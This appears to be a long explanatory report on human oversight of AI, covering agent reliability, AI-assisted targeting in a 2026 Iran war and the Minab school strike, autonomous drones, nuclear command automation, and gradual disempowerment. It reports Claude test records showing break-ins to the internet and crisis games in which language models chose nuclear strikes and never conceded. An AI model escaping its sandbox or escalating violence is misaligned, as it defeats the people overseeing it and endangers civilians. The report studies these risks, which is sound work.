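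In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked a larger group of 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that the researchers had no firm view.

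AI experts seem to want control over AI as much as the public does. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew found that 57% of the experts it surveyed wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, compared with 55% of the public. None of these surveys measures how often agents fail, so the tests and incidents deserve more weight.

### Rapid improvement and human error

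The evidence against relying on agents comes from systems that developers are quickly replacing. The share of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks that agents did not finish alone fell from 77% in March to 54% in October, a relative drop of 30%. If it kept falling by 30% every seven months, agents would finish 99% of these tasks unaided in about six and a half years. If instead the ratio of successes to failures kept growing at the same rate as in those seven months, they would reach 99% in less than three years. Seven months of data can't show which estimate is closer, especially since the researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned to agents.

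People also make mistakes, and critics of AI sometimes compare it with a perfect worker. OpenAI's 46% would be more informative if we knew how many of the same tasks a new colleague could finish without asking for help. In Anthropic's experiment on approval fatigue, human reviewers let through most of the dangerous commands that an automated check blocked. When a decision is frequent and each mistake does little harm, an employer can count the errors that people and the AI make and choose whichever makes fewer. If people make mistakes 8% of the time and an agent makes the same kind of mistakes 5% of the time, the agent should get the job.

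That comparison is much harder when a few rare mistakes cause most of the damage. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this as common among agents, with most failures harmless and some catastrophic. Suppose an agent makes a $100 mistake on one task in 20 and a $10 million mistake on one task in 100,000. The small mistakes cost an average of $5 per task and the large ones $100. A trial of 1,000 tasks would reveal about 50 small mistakes but have a 99% chance of missing the large one, so the buyer would estimate the cost at $5 per task instead of $105.

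Anthropic's first scan found three break-ins in about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. A trial of 1,000 such tests would probably have found none. Aviation regulators deal with even rarer failures, aiming for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. But they can inspect the design of an engine or a flight computer as well as its record, and nobody can yet inspect a large AI model in the same way.

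People also make rare, terrible mistakes, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once, as several Waymo cars did at the construction closure in California. This also makes copies poor checks on one another. If three independent reviewers each miss 1% of errors, all three will miss about one error in a million, whereas three copies of one model with the same miss rate could all miss almost one in a hundred.

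Because agents are inconsistent, as Rabanser and colleagues found, running one several times can correct some of its mistakes. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, taking the majority answer from three runs raises that to about 90%. If it always fails on the same fifth of tasks, voting leaves it at 80%. Real agents are probably somewhere in between. Copies that can communicate are less reliable than in either case, because one can lead the others into its mistake, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

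A buyer could have a different company's model do the checking, although models that learned from much of the same text may share some blind spots. The buyer can easily count how often both models miss the same common error, but would need hundreds of thousands of runs to find even a handful of examples of an error that occurs once in 47,000 runs.

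## Choosing targets in war

Armed forces began using AI in decisions that kill people before it was reliable. The American military has used it to help choose bombing targets since at least February 2024. Officers still approve the strikes, but in the 2026 war on Iran they approved so many that critics doubt anyone could have checked them carefully. In Ukraine, jamming can cut a drone off from its operator, which gives both armies a reason to build drones that can finish an attack on their own.

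### From a satellite image to a strike

The main American targeting software is Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes most of the steps below.

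| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an object | Marks possible targets in satellite and drone images with a yellow box | Check the label |
| Gathering other evidence | Puts radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map, and looks for patterns | Interpret the evidence |
| Choosing the target | Suggests targets and ranks them | Decide whether each target is lawful and worth striking |
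| Choosing the weapon | Ranks the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike | Pick one |
| Striking | Passes on the order | Give the order |
| Checking the result | Shows video of the site | Judge the damage |

People therefore still make the final choice of target and order the strike, while software gathers and analyzes much of the information. Like the loan officer, a military officer who approves a target relies on a file that software prepared.

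AI has made choosing targets much faster. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS considers that this speed does not reduce rigour or judgement, but gives no error rates to support that.

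The few public figures on accuracy are less favorable. According to Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since. But even if it recognized every truck correctly, that would not establish whether a particular truck is a lawful target.

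### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about ten times what had been possible without it. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya, citing The Washington Post, reported that the system suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

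A thousand targets in a day works out at one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer than that for each one because people work in parallel. If 20 teams had split the work, each would have had almost half an hour per target.

Much of the review also happened before the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that fixed sites such as military bases usually come from lists the United States has compiled over decades. Military lawyers examine those lists, and reviewers normally look at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

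The average could also make some reviews look more careful than they were. Suppose planners spent an hour on each of 900 fixed sites before the war and ten seconds on each of 100 targets that turned up during the day. The pace of strikes would be the same if they had spent equal time on all 1,000. Telling the two cases apart would require records of each review, and the Pentagon has not published any.

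Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an Israeli intelligence source who described approving targets in Gaza from a system called Lavender, which at one stage had identified 37,000 people. The source said they spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Oversight of this kind is nominal, but one person's account is not enough to show how common it was.

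Steven Feldstein, a former American official, thinks the same danger exists in the war on Iran. He told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that operators have very little time to review targets and will make mistakes as a result.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to O'Connor, they killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts differ slightly.

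The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* describes how it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. By 2026 anyone could see the sports field and the blue and pink walls in satellite images. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as military, and officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, reportedly used that listing to set the missiles' coordinates without checking whether it was current.

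Press reports disagree about how much AI contributed. In March, Albergotti blamed people, arguing that analysts had missed public information about the school and changes in the satellite images, and that an internet search could have prevented the strike. In September, Bloomberg reported a broader set of causes, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists these causes as flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

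The two accounts can both be right. People failed to correct a database, the software drew on it, and other people trusted the result. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the investigation, so its report is better evidence of what the investigators think. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site years earlier, but the analyst's note did not reach the people choosing targets because their computer systems were not connected.

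The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings, but it had not done so by November 26, almost nine months after the strike. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision.

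David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes that a human made the final decision in Minab. If so, having a human in the loop did not prevent the disaster, and more time might not have helped. An officer who spent an hour on the same file would still have seen the site listed as a naval base. As Just Security points out, a military lawyer who relied on the outdated listing would not have found the error.

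The reviewers needed independent information, such as a comparison of old and new images. Software can make that comparison for a thousand sites much faster than people can. Reports partly blame AI for the mistaken strike. Central Command has responded by tightening its procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

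The Pentagon had also removed people whose job was to prevent such strikes, though not because a machine could do their work. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme launched in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year.

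### The pressure for speed

Some military decisions leave no time for a person to approve each shot. A missile that appears 25 kilometres from a ship and flies at 280 metres a second arrives in about 90 seconds. For this reason, US Navy ships have since 1980 carried the Phalanx gun, which can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically while the crew watches, an arrangement known as having humans "on the loop". Decisions to strike a mobile rocket launcher are also urgent, though less so, because the launcher can drive away minutes after firing.

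The building in Minab was a fixed target, and planners had ten years to notice that it had become a school. They could have taken another day to check without much military disadvantage, unless the attack depended on hitting every site at once. The time pressure came from the decision to strike so many targets in one day, and better software made that decision possible.

It is also unclear how much the speed of the strikes accomplished. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but in November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Feldstein argues that leaders confused the pace of strikes with victory.

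The benefits of speed are clearer when AI warns people of danger. The head of the Air Force's special operations command said that AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence about threats to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Crews can use the warning to avoid the threat, without a machine deciding whom to kill.

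### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

Most small attack drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link. The operator watches video from the drone and steers it into the target. A jammer drowns out the link with noise on the same frequencies. This often happens in the last few hundred metres, where the drone is close to the enemy's jammers and low enough for hills or buildings to block its signal.

Developers responded by putting a small computer on the drone. The operator selects a vehicle on the screen, and the drone tracks it on video and steers itself, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need about seven drones per hit without it and fewer than two with it. Her figures don't come from a controlled trial, but an army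 would find even a much smaller improvement hard to refuse.

A person still chooses the target in this arrangement, but may be unable to stop the attack afterwards. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 25 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. If the link has failed and a child walks up to the vehicle during that time, nobody can call off the attack. The operator is out of the loop for those seconds, though so is a gunner who has fired an artillery shell.

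A drone that searches an area and chooses its own target would take over much more of the decision. Ukrainian developers told American military reporters they were not ready for this. One of them, Matviyuk, said automatic targeting finds fewer than half the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the reporters said it left the final strike to people because the risk of hitting civilians was too high, according to Air Force Times. Companies have a reason to present themselves as careful, and they don't control what soldiers do with their drones.

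An army can counter jamming without making its drones autonomous. Both armies also fly drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, which a radio jammer cannot affect. The operator keeps control until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so an army has to decide whether keeping the operator in control is worth those drawbacks.

### What the Pentagon's own rule requires

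American policy does not require a person to approve every strike. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might do that by deciding where and when to release a weapon and what kinds of object it may attack. The weapon could then select a particular target without further human approval.

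The directive does require developers to test an autonomous weapon under realistic conditions, and senior officials must normally approve it before development and again before the military uses it. Supervised defences such as the Phalanx don't need this approval, and neither do weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the approval if there is an urgent military need.

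The directive offered little protection in Minab because it governs weapons, not the software that recommends targets. A Tomahawk missile that flies to coordinates chosen by an officer is not an autonomous weapon, even if software recommended them.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The directive is also only a policy, so the department can rewrite it. That mattered in early 2026, when the Pentagon renegotiated its contract with Anthropic. The existing terms barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. CSIS reports that the Pentagon wanted to replace those limits with permission for "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

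Amodei wrote in February that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI was not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to use Claude this way, and that a supplier should not dictate what the military may lawfully do. That position is reasonable if the law sets firm limits. But no American law generally bans autonomous weapons, so allowing "any lawful use" would have let the Pentagon largely set the limits itself.

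The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which requires Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from the products they use in that work. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results as of mid-2026.

Despite the refusal, American forces relied on Claude for the first strikes on Iran, even as the Pentagon was severing ties with Anthropic, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran*. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide the military with their technology on classified networks. By June, Project Maven was also using Grok, an AI model from Elon Musk's company, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

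OpenAI's published terms prohibit its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy doesn't require that control for every strike, so the terms offer less protection than they appear to.

### The proposals in the Senate

Some senators want Congress to set the limits instead. In March 2026 Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from killing people with autonomous weapons unless a human authorises it. The bill also covers domestic surveillance and nuclear launch.

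The Senate's human-control provisions are still proposals, and would bind the Pentagon only if both houses of Congress passed them and the president signed them, most plausibly as part of the annual defence bill. Until then, the directive is the main restraint.

A law of this kind would mainly affect weapons that independently search for people to attack. It would probably allow the drones that finish an attack after losing their link to an operator, because the operator has already chosen the target. It would not have prevented the strike on Minab if, as Petraeus believes, a human approved it.

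### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

People make terrible targeting mistakes without AI. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crew members had reported that the plane was descending towards them, but the ship's computers showed it climbing. A machine would not have been frightened and could have kept reading the altitude correctly. Unmanned weapons also spare soldiers' lives, since no pilot dies when a drone crashes.

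Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which can cause horrific accidents and still be safer on average. Outsiders can check the crash records of self-driving cars, but the US military apparently does not keep comparable records. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An official had said that AI helped identify the targets that night. When Airwars and The Independent asked about his death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had been involved. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one of those the official meant.

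If the military can't tell which strikes used AI, nobody can compare their error rate with that of other strikes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine decides.

A lower error rate could also come with more deaths. Suppose a military strikes 100 targets a day and 2% of the strikes are mistakes, or two a day. If AI halves the error rate but allows 1,000 strikes a day, there will be ten mistakes a day. The extra strikes might shorten a war and save lives overall, but that needs separate evidence, and the war on Iran is poor evidence for it.

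### Who answers for a mistake

The other objection is that fast, machine-assisted targeting leaves nobody accountable. A United Nations mission found grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. According to Just Security, a conviction under international law is unlikely, because prosecutors would have to prove intent, and an outdated database entry suggests negligence. American military law also punishes dereliction of duty, which requires no intent to hit a school, but a prosecutor would have to tie the failure to a particular person.

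It is difficult to hold anyone responsible for a mistaken strike when an analyst's note goes missing, an agency fails to update a record, software recommends the site and an officer approves it. Each person involved can blame someone else. The officer is the easiest to blame, but may have had the least chance of discovering the error.

Militaries struck the wrong targets long before Maven. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners reportedly relied on an outdated map. The Central Intelligence Agency was able to dismiss one officer and reprimand six others the following year because investigators could reconstruct who had done what. If the military cannot say whether AI was involved in a strike, it will struggle to work out who was responsible for a mistake.

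## The decision to use nuclear weapons

Armed forces that let software suggest bombing targets still insist that only people may decide to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said so in some form, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Rival governments rarely agree this widely that a person must stay in charge, but their promises cover different things and none is an enforceable treaty.

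### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the main statements.

| Commitment | Key wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper by the United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" the decision | Preparing the decision and carrying it out |
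| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision itself |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the president's order |
| US report, May 2026 | a human "in the loop" in all cases "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Preparing the decision and carrying it out |
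| Russian report, May 2026 | human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" | Nuclear weapons in general |

A government could keep the promise that Biden and Xi made even if software did all the analysis and a leader merely said yes. The joint paper of 2022 goes further. Its most important word is "informing", which means that people must also be involved in the critical steps before the decision, but nobody has defined "critical". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, points out that the paper never mentions AI (Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). The American wording of 2026 leaves out "all actions critical to". The omission may be accidental, but one analyst reading a machine's summary might be enough to satisfy the new wording.

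Only section 1638 is a law, and it is a statement of policy that Congress can change. The joint paper and the two reports were submissions to conferences on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Biden–Xi promise comes from accounts of a meeting. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions and no active talks on how to apply the principle. Russia has objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. A treaty would also be hard to verify, because satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether a computer could launch the missiles without a person's approval.

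The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). The agreement is broader but vaguer than the promise of 2024, and neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

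### How people can lose influence and still give the order

According to *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024), an American president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike and would have less than ten minutes to respond to an incoming one. Nobody can examine raw satellite data in that time, so the president would rely on a warning that others had filtered and options that others had prepared.

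If software filters the warnings, it largely determines whether the president hears of an attack. If it also ranks the options, it can rule out most of them before the president sees them. Suppose a program considers 40 responses and shows the president the three it rates highest, all of them military. The president can choose any of the three, but doesn't learn that the program ranked a call to Moscow fourth. Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, warns of menus like this in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. Time pressure makes the problem worse, because a leader with four minutes left has more reason to accept the first option.

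Shanahan thinks leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they see. Nuclear decisions draw on ordinary intelligence and on many connected systems. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of these systems. In 2025 he saw no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But Kimball reports that in March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, for analysing large amounts of data. The Pentagon also plans to link nuclear command with a joint command system that relies on AI to interpret incoming information, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

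Some uses of AI could inform decisions about nuclear weapons while leaving them to people. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage base and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts connected them only in January 1963, after the missile crisis was over (O'Brien, *Whither Skynet?*, 2019). During the crisis, American commanders had been planning to invade an island that probably held nuclear warheads. Software that matched the photographs in time would have given the people making the decision better information.

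To keep AI away from nuclear launches, Kimball proposes "firebreaks" such as physically disconnecting AI warning systems from launch systems and barring AI from selecting nuclear targets.

### Petrov's false alarm

On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker where the Soviet military watched for American missiles. The warning system reported one launch, then four more (Sweeney 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the satellite alarm. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he could not be certain. He had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in an attack, and radar showed none.

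He was also likely to be right. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack and gives one false alarm every ten years. If a surprise attack comes once in a thousand years, about 99% of the alarms will be false. Even if engineers reduce false alarms to one every hundred years, about 91% of the alarms will still be false.

The common claim that Petrov saved the world is probably an overstatement, because several levels of command stood above him and Soviet plans at the time relied on waiting for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before retaliating. But he did correct a computer, and he could do so because he had a second source of information. The officers who approved the strike on the school in Minab had no comparable source available.

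Another program, VRYAN, served Soviet leaders less well that year. It estimated the risk of an American first strike but could not launch weapons itself. Officials fed it mostly data that confirmed their fears. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that this bias contributed to a scare in which Soviet nuclear forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise.

### How automatic Perimeter was

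The Soviet Union came closest to automating a nuclear launch with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which went on duty in 1985. Its purpose was to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz describe most of the steps:

1. Someone in authority turns the system on, presumably in a crisis.
2. Sensors look for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
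3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it can't, it treats the leaders as dead and passes launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.
5. Special missiles then take off and transmit launch codes to the surviving nuclear forces.

Accounts differ on whether the officer in step 4 had a choice. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) wrote that Perimeter could launch thousands of warheads automatically. But an account of Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system, calls it "partially automatic" (West Hawaii Today, 2012). The version with an officer is more convincing because it fits what the people who built the system have said. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it, but how much a person decides today is not public.

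The officer would have been part of the decision but would have had almost no information. With no word from Moscow and sensors indicating explosions, an officer who refused to launch would have had to doubt both signs of an attack without being able to check either.

In interviews with *Wired*, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, Zheleznyakov, said Perimeter was also meant to restrain their own side. If leaders knew that retaliation was certain even after their deaths, they could wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching at once. Automating the last step of retaliation could in this way give people more time to judge whether an attack was real.

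### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in deterrence, argued for a more ambitious system that would automate the response to a nuclear attack. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States and one from a submarine about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six. They feared that a president would run out of time to respond, and that an enemy who noticed this might be tempted to strike first. They considered three other remedies, all with serious drawbacks: weapons that could survive a first strike, a policy of striking first, and putting the enemy under the same time pressure.

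Their 2024 version gives the president a larger role. After taking office, the president would review possible attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of that choice during an attack. In automatic mode, it would identify the attack, find the closest scenario and order the chosen response itself. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before a warning went forward, and a person would step in if they didn't.

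The best argument for this design is that people decide badly when they have only a few minutes and have never practised. A machine that required both satellites and radar to confirm an attack would also have rejected the false alarm of 1983 without relying on an officer like Petrov. But it could match an attack only to scenarios that people had imagined in peacetime. Lowther and McGiffin concede that presidents may refuse to choose in advance, and in 2019 they acknowledged that a machine cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as it can with the board game Go.

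O'Brien replied that the new missiles change little. Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary missile, so it allows more warning time, and submarines have carried cruise missiles for decades. American submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate later. In a crisis, an enemy would feed the system false data and destroy the sensors it relies on. O'Brien preferred mobile command posts or a presidential plane that can refuel in the air, because either would allow more time without handing over the decision.

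Automating a nuclear launch might still make the threat of one more convincing. In the game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on British members of parliament and the public by describing a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Some participants read that Vladimir Putin would decide whether to answer NATO strikes with a nuclear weapon, and others read that a computer would launch one automatically. All three studies found some evidence that the automated threat was more credible or more effective, though the results were inconsistent. The researchers do not recommend building such a system, but they think leaders may have a reason to want one.

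### Language models in crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games, for 329 turns in all. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of random accidents that Payne had built into the game. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

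Time pressure seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain part of the gap.

Two studies from August 2026 used simpler set-ups. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move of a board game in which launching a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but they chose either to threaten or to use them in 8% to 23%, depending on the model.

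All three studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results.

| Study | Task | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | A crisis game lasting many turns | 64% of games |
| Touchent | The last move against a defenceless opponent | 93% to 100% of runs |

Longer games explain some of the difference. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance on each turn would add up to about 27% per game. The rest must come from how the researchers set up the choice. In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when it was already winning. Telling it to reason in English raised that to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese lowered it to 37%.

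Such games are poor evidence of what an AI would do in command of real weapons, because they leave out allies, advisers and the option of asking for more information, and all the models tested are older than today's best. People also behave differently in games than in real crises. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which 11% to 21% of groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command launched a nuclear attack in one scenario, whereas no leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

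The finding most relevant to real command is that the models often answered the same question differently. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. A president who consulted such a model could be pushed toward or away from using nuclear weapons, depending on which answer came first.

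### Why the line has held

The obvious explanation for leaving this decision to people is the size of the possible loss. Suppose a mistaken launch would kill a million people and each life is valued at $10 million. If a machine would order such a launch once in a million warnings, and a president would catch one in ten of these mistakes, each review by the president is worth $1 million. These numbers are invented, but the benefit is far larger than anyone's pay for the time a review takes.

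Nobody could establish the error rate of a machine that decides whether to use nuclear weapons, because there is no data on how a nuclear exchange unfolds or which responses would end it. Engineers can measure how well software detects a missile launch, since frequent test launches provide plenty of data.

Leaders may also want to keep the power for themselves, though some have been willing to share it when they feared they might die before they could use it. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders authority to launch in some circumstances, and Soviet leaders accepted Perimeter.

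That suggests the most important reason is that automation would gain so little. A company that stops approving an AI agent's commands saves its staff hundreds of interruptions a day. Removing a president from a decision that may never arise saves a few minutes, and a country with submarines at sea doesn't need those minutes to retaliate. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow launch by algorithm, even though they have not formally renounced it. The small gain may explain why, since they are disavowing something they don't want to do.

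A country would gain more from automating the launch decision if it expected to lose its weapons in a first strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Shanahan warns that AI could also become so good at finding submarines and mobile missiles that stronger states would doubt they could retaliate. They would then have a reason to automate the launch decision, even if they had kept AI out of their own command systems.

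## The argument that competition will remove people everywhere

A country gains little from automating a nuclear launch, but a company can gain a lot from letting AI set its prices, choose its suppliers and screen its job applicants. Once its rivals do this, the company may feel it has to follow. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that such pressure could remove people from nearly every important decision. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government that eventually becomes irreversible.

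Many earlier warnings of an AI catastrophe involved a powerful system that deceives its makers and seizes control. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

### How the argument works

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the reasons why institutions serve people's interests at all, however imperfectly. One is that people can vote, strike or shop elsewhere. Another is that institutions need people. A government that relies on its citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff its offices has to keep most of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This need may protect people more than elections do, but it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. The argument then goes as follows:

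1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most kinds of work, including making decisions. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as arithmetic, and workers moved on to other tasks. AI may be able to do those as well.
2. Organisations that delegate decisions to AI outcompete those that don't. An AI system never sleeps, and a company can copy it for the price of the computing power, whereas a new employee takes years to train. Employers also have to follow minimum-wage and safety laws for people but face few equivalent costs for AI.
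3. Institutions stop depending on people, so they have less reason to serve them.
4. Losses in the economy, culture and government reinforce one another, which makes each harder to reverse.
5. People can no longer influence what happens, and may eventually struggle to obtain even food and energy.

Expectations can speed this up. If students and employers believe AI will soon do a job, they have less reason to invest in the skills for it. If American hospitals had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, they would now have fewer radiologists and would need to rely more on AI, whether or not it was ready.

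A café sells coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers get their money by working. If AI does the work, the income will go to whoever owns the AI, and businesses will produce what those owners want. People might still become richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

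According to the paper, a government that lives on taxes from AI companies might behave like one that lives on oil revenue. Rulers of oil states need less from taxpayers and tend to pay less attention to them. A government funded by AI companies could also automate its police and army, whose members can now refuse an order to fire on a crowd. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway has earned a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, so a lot may depend on how well a country's institutions work before the money arrives.

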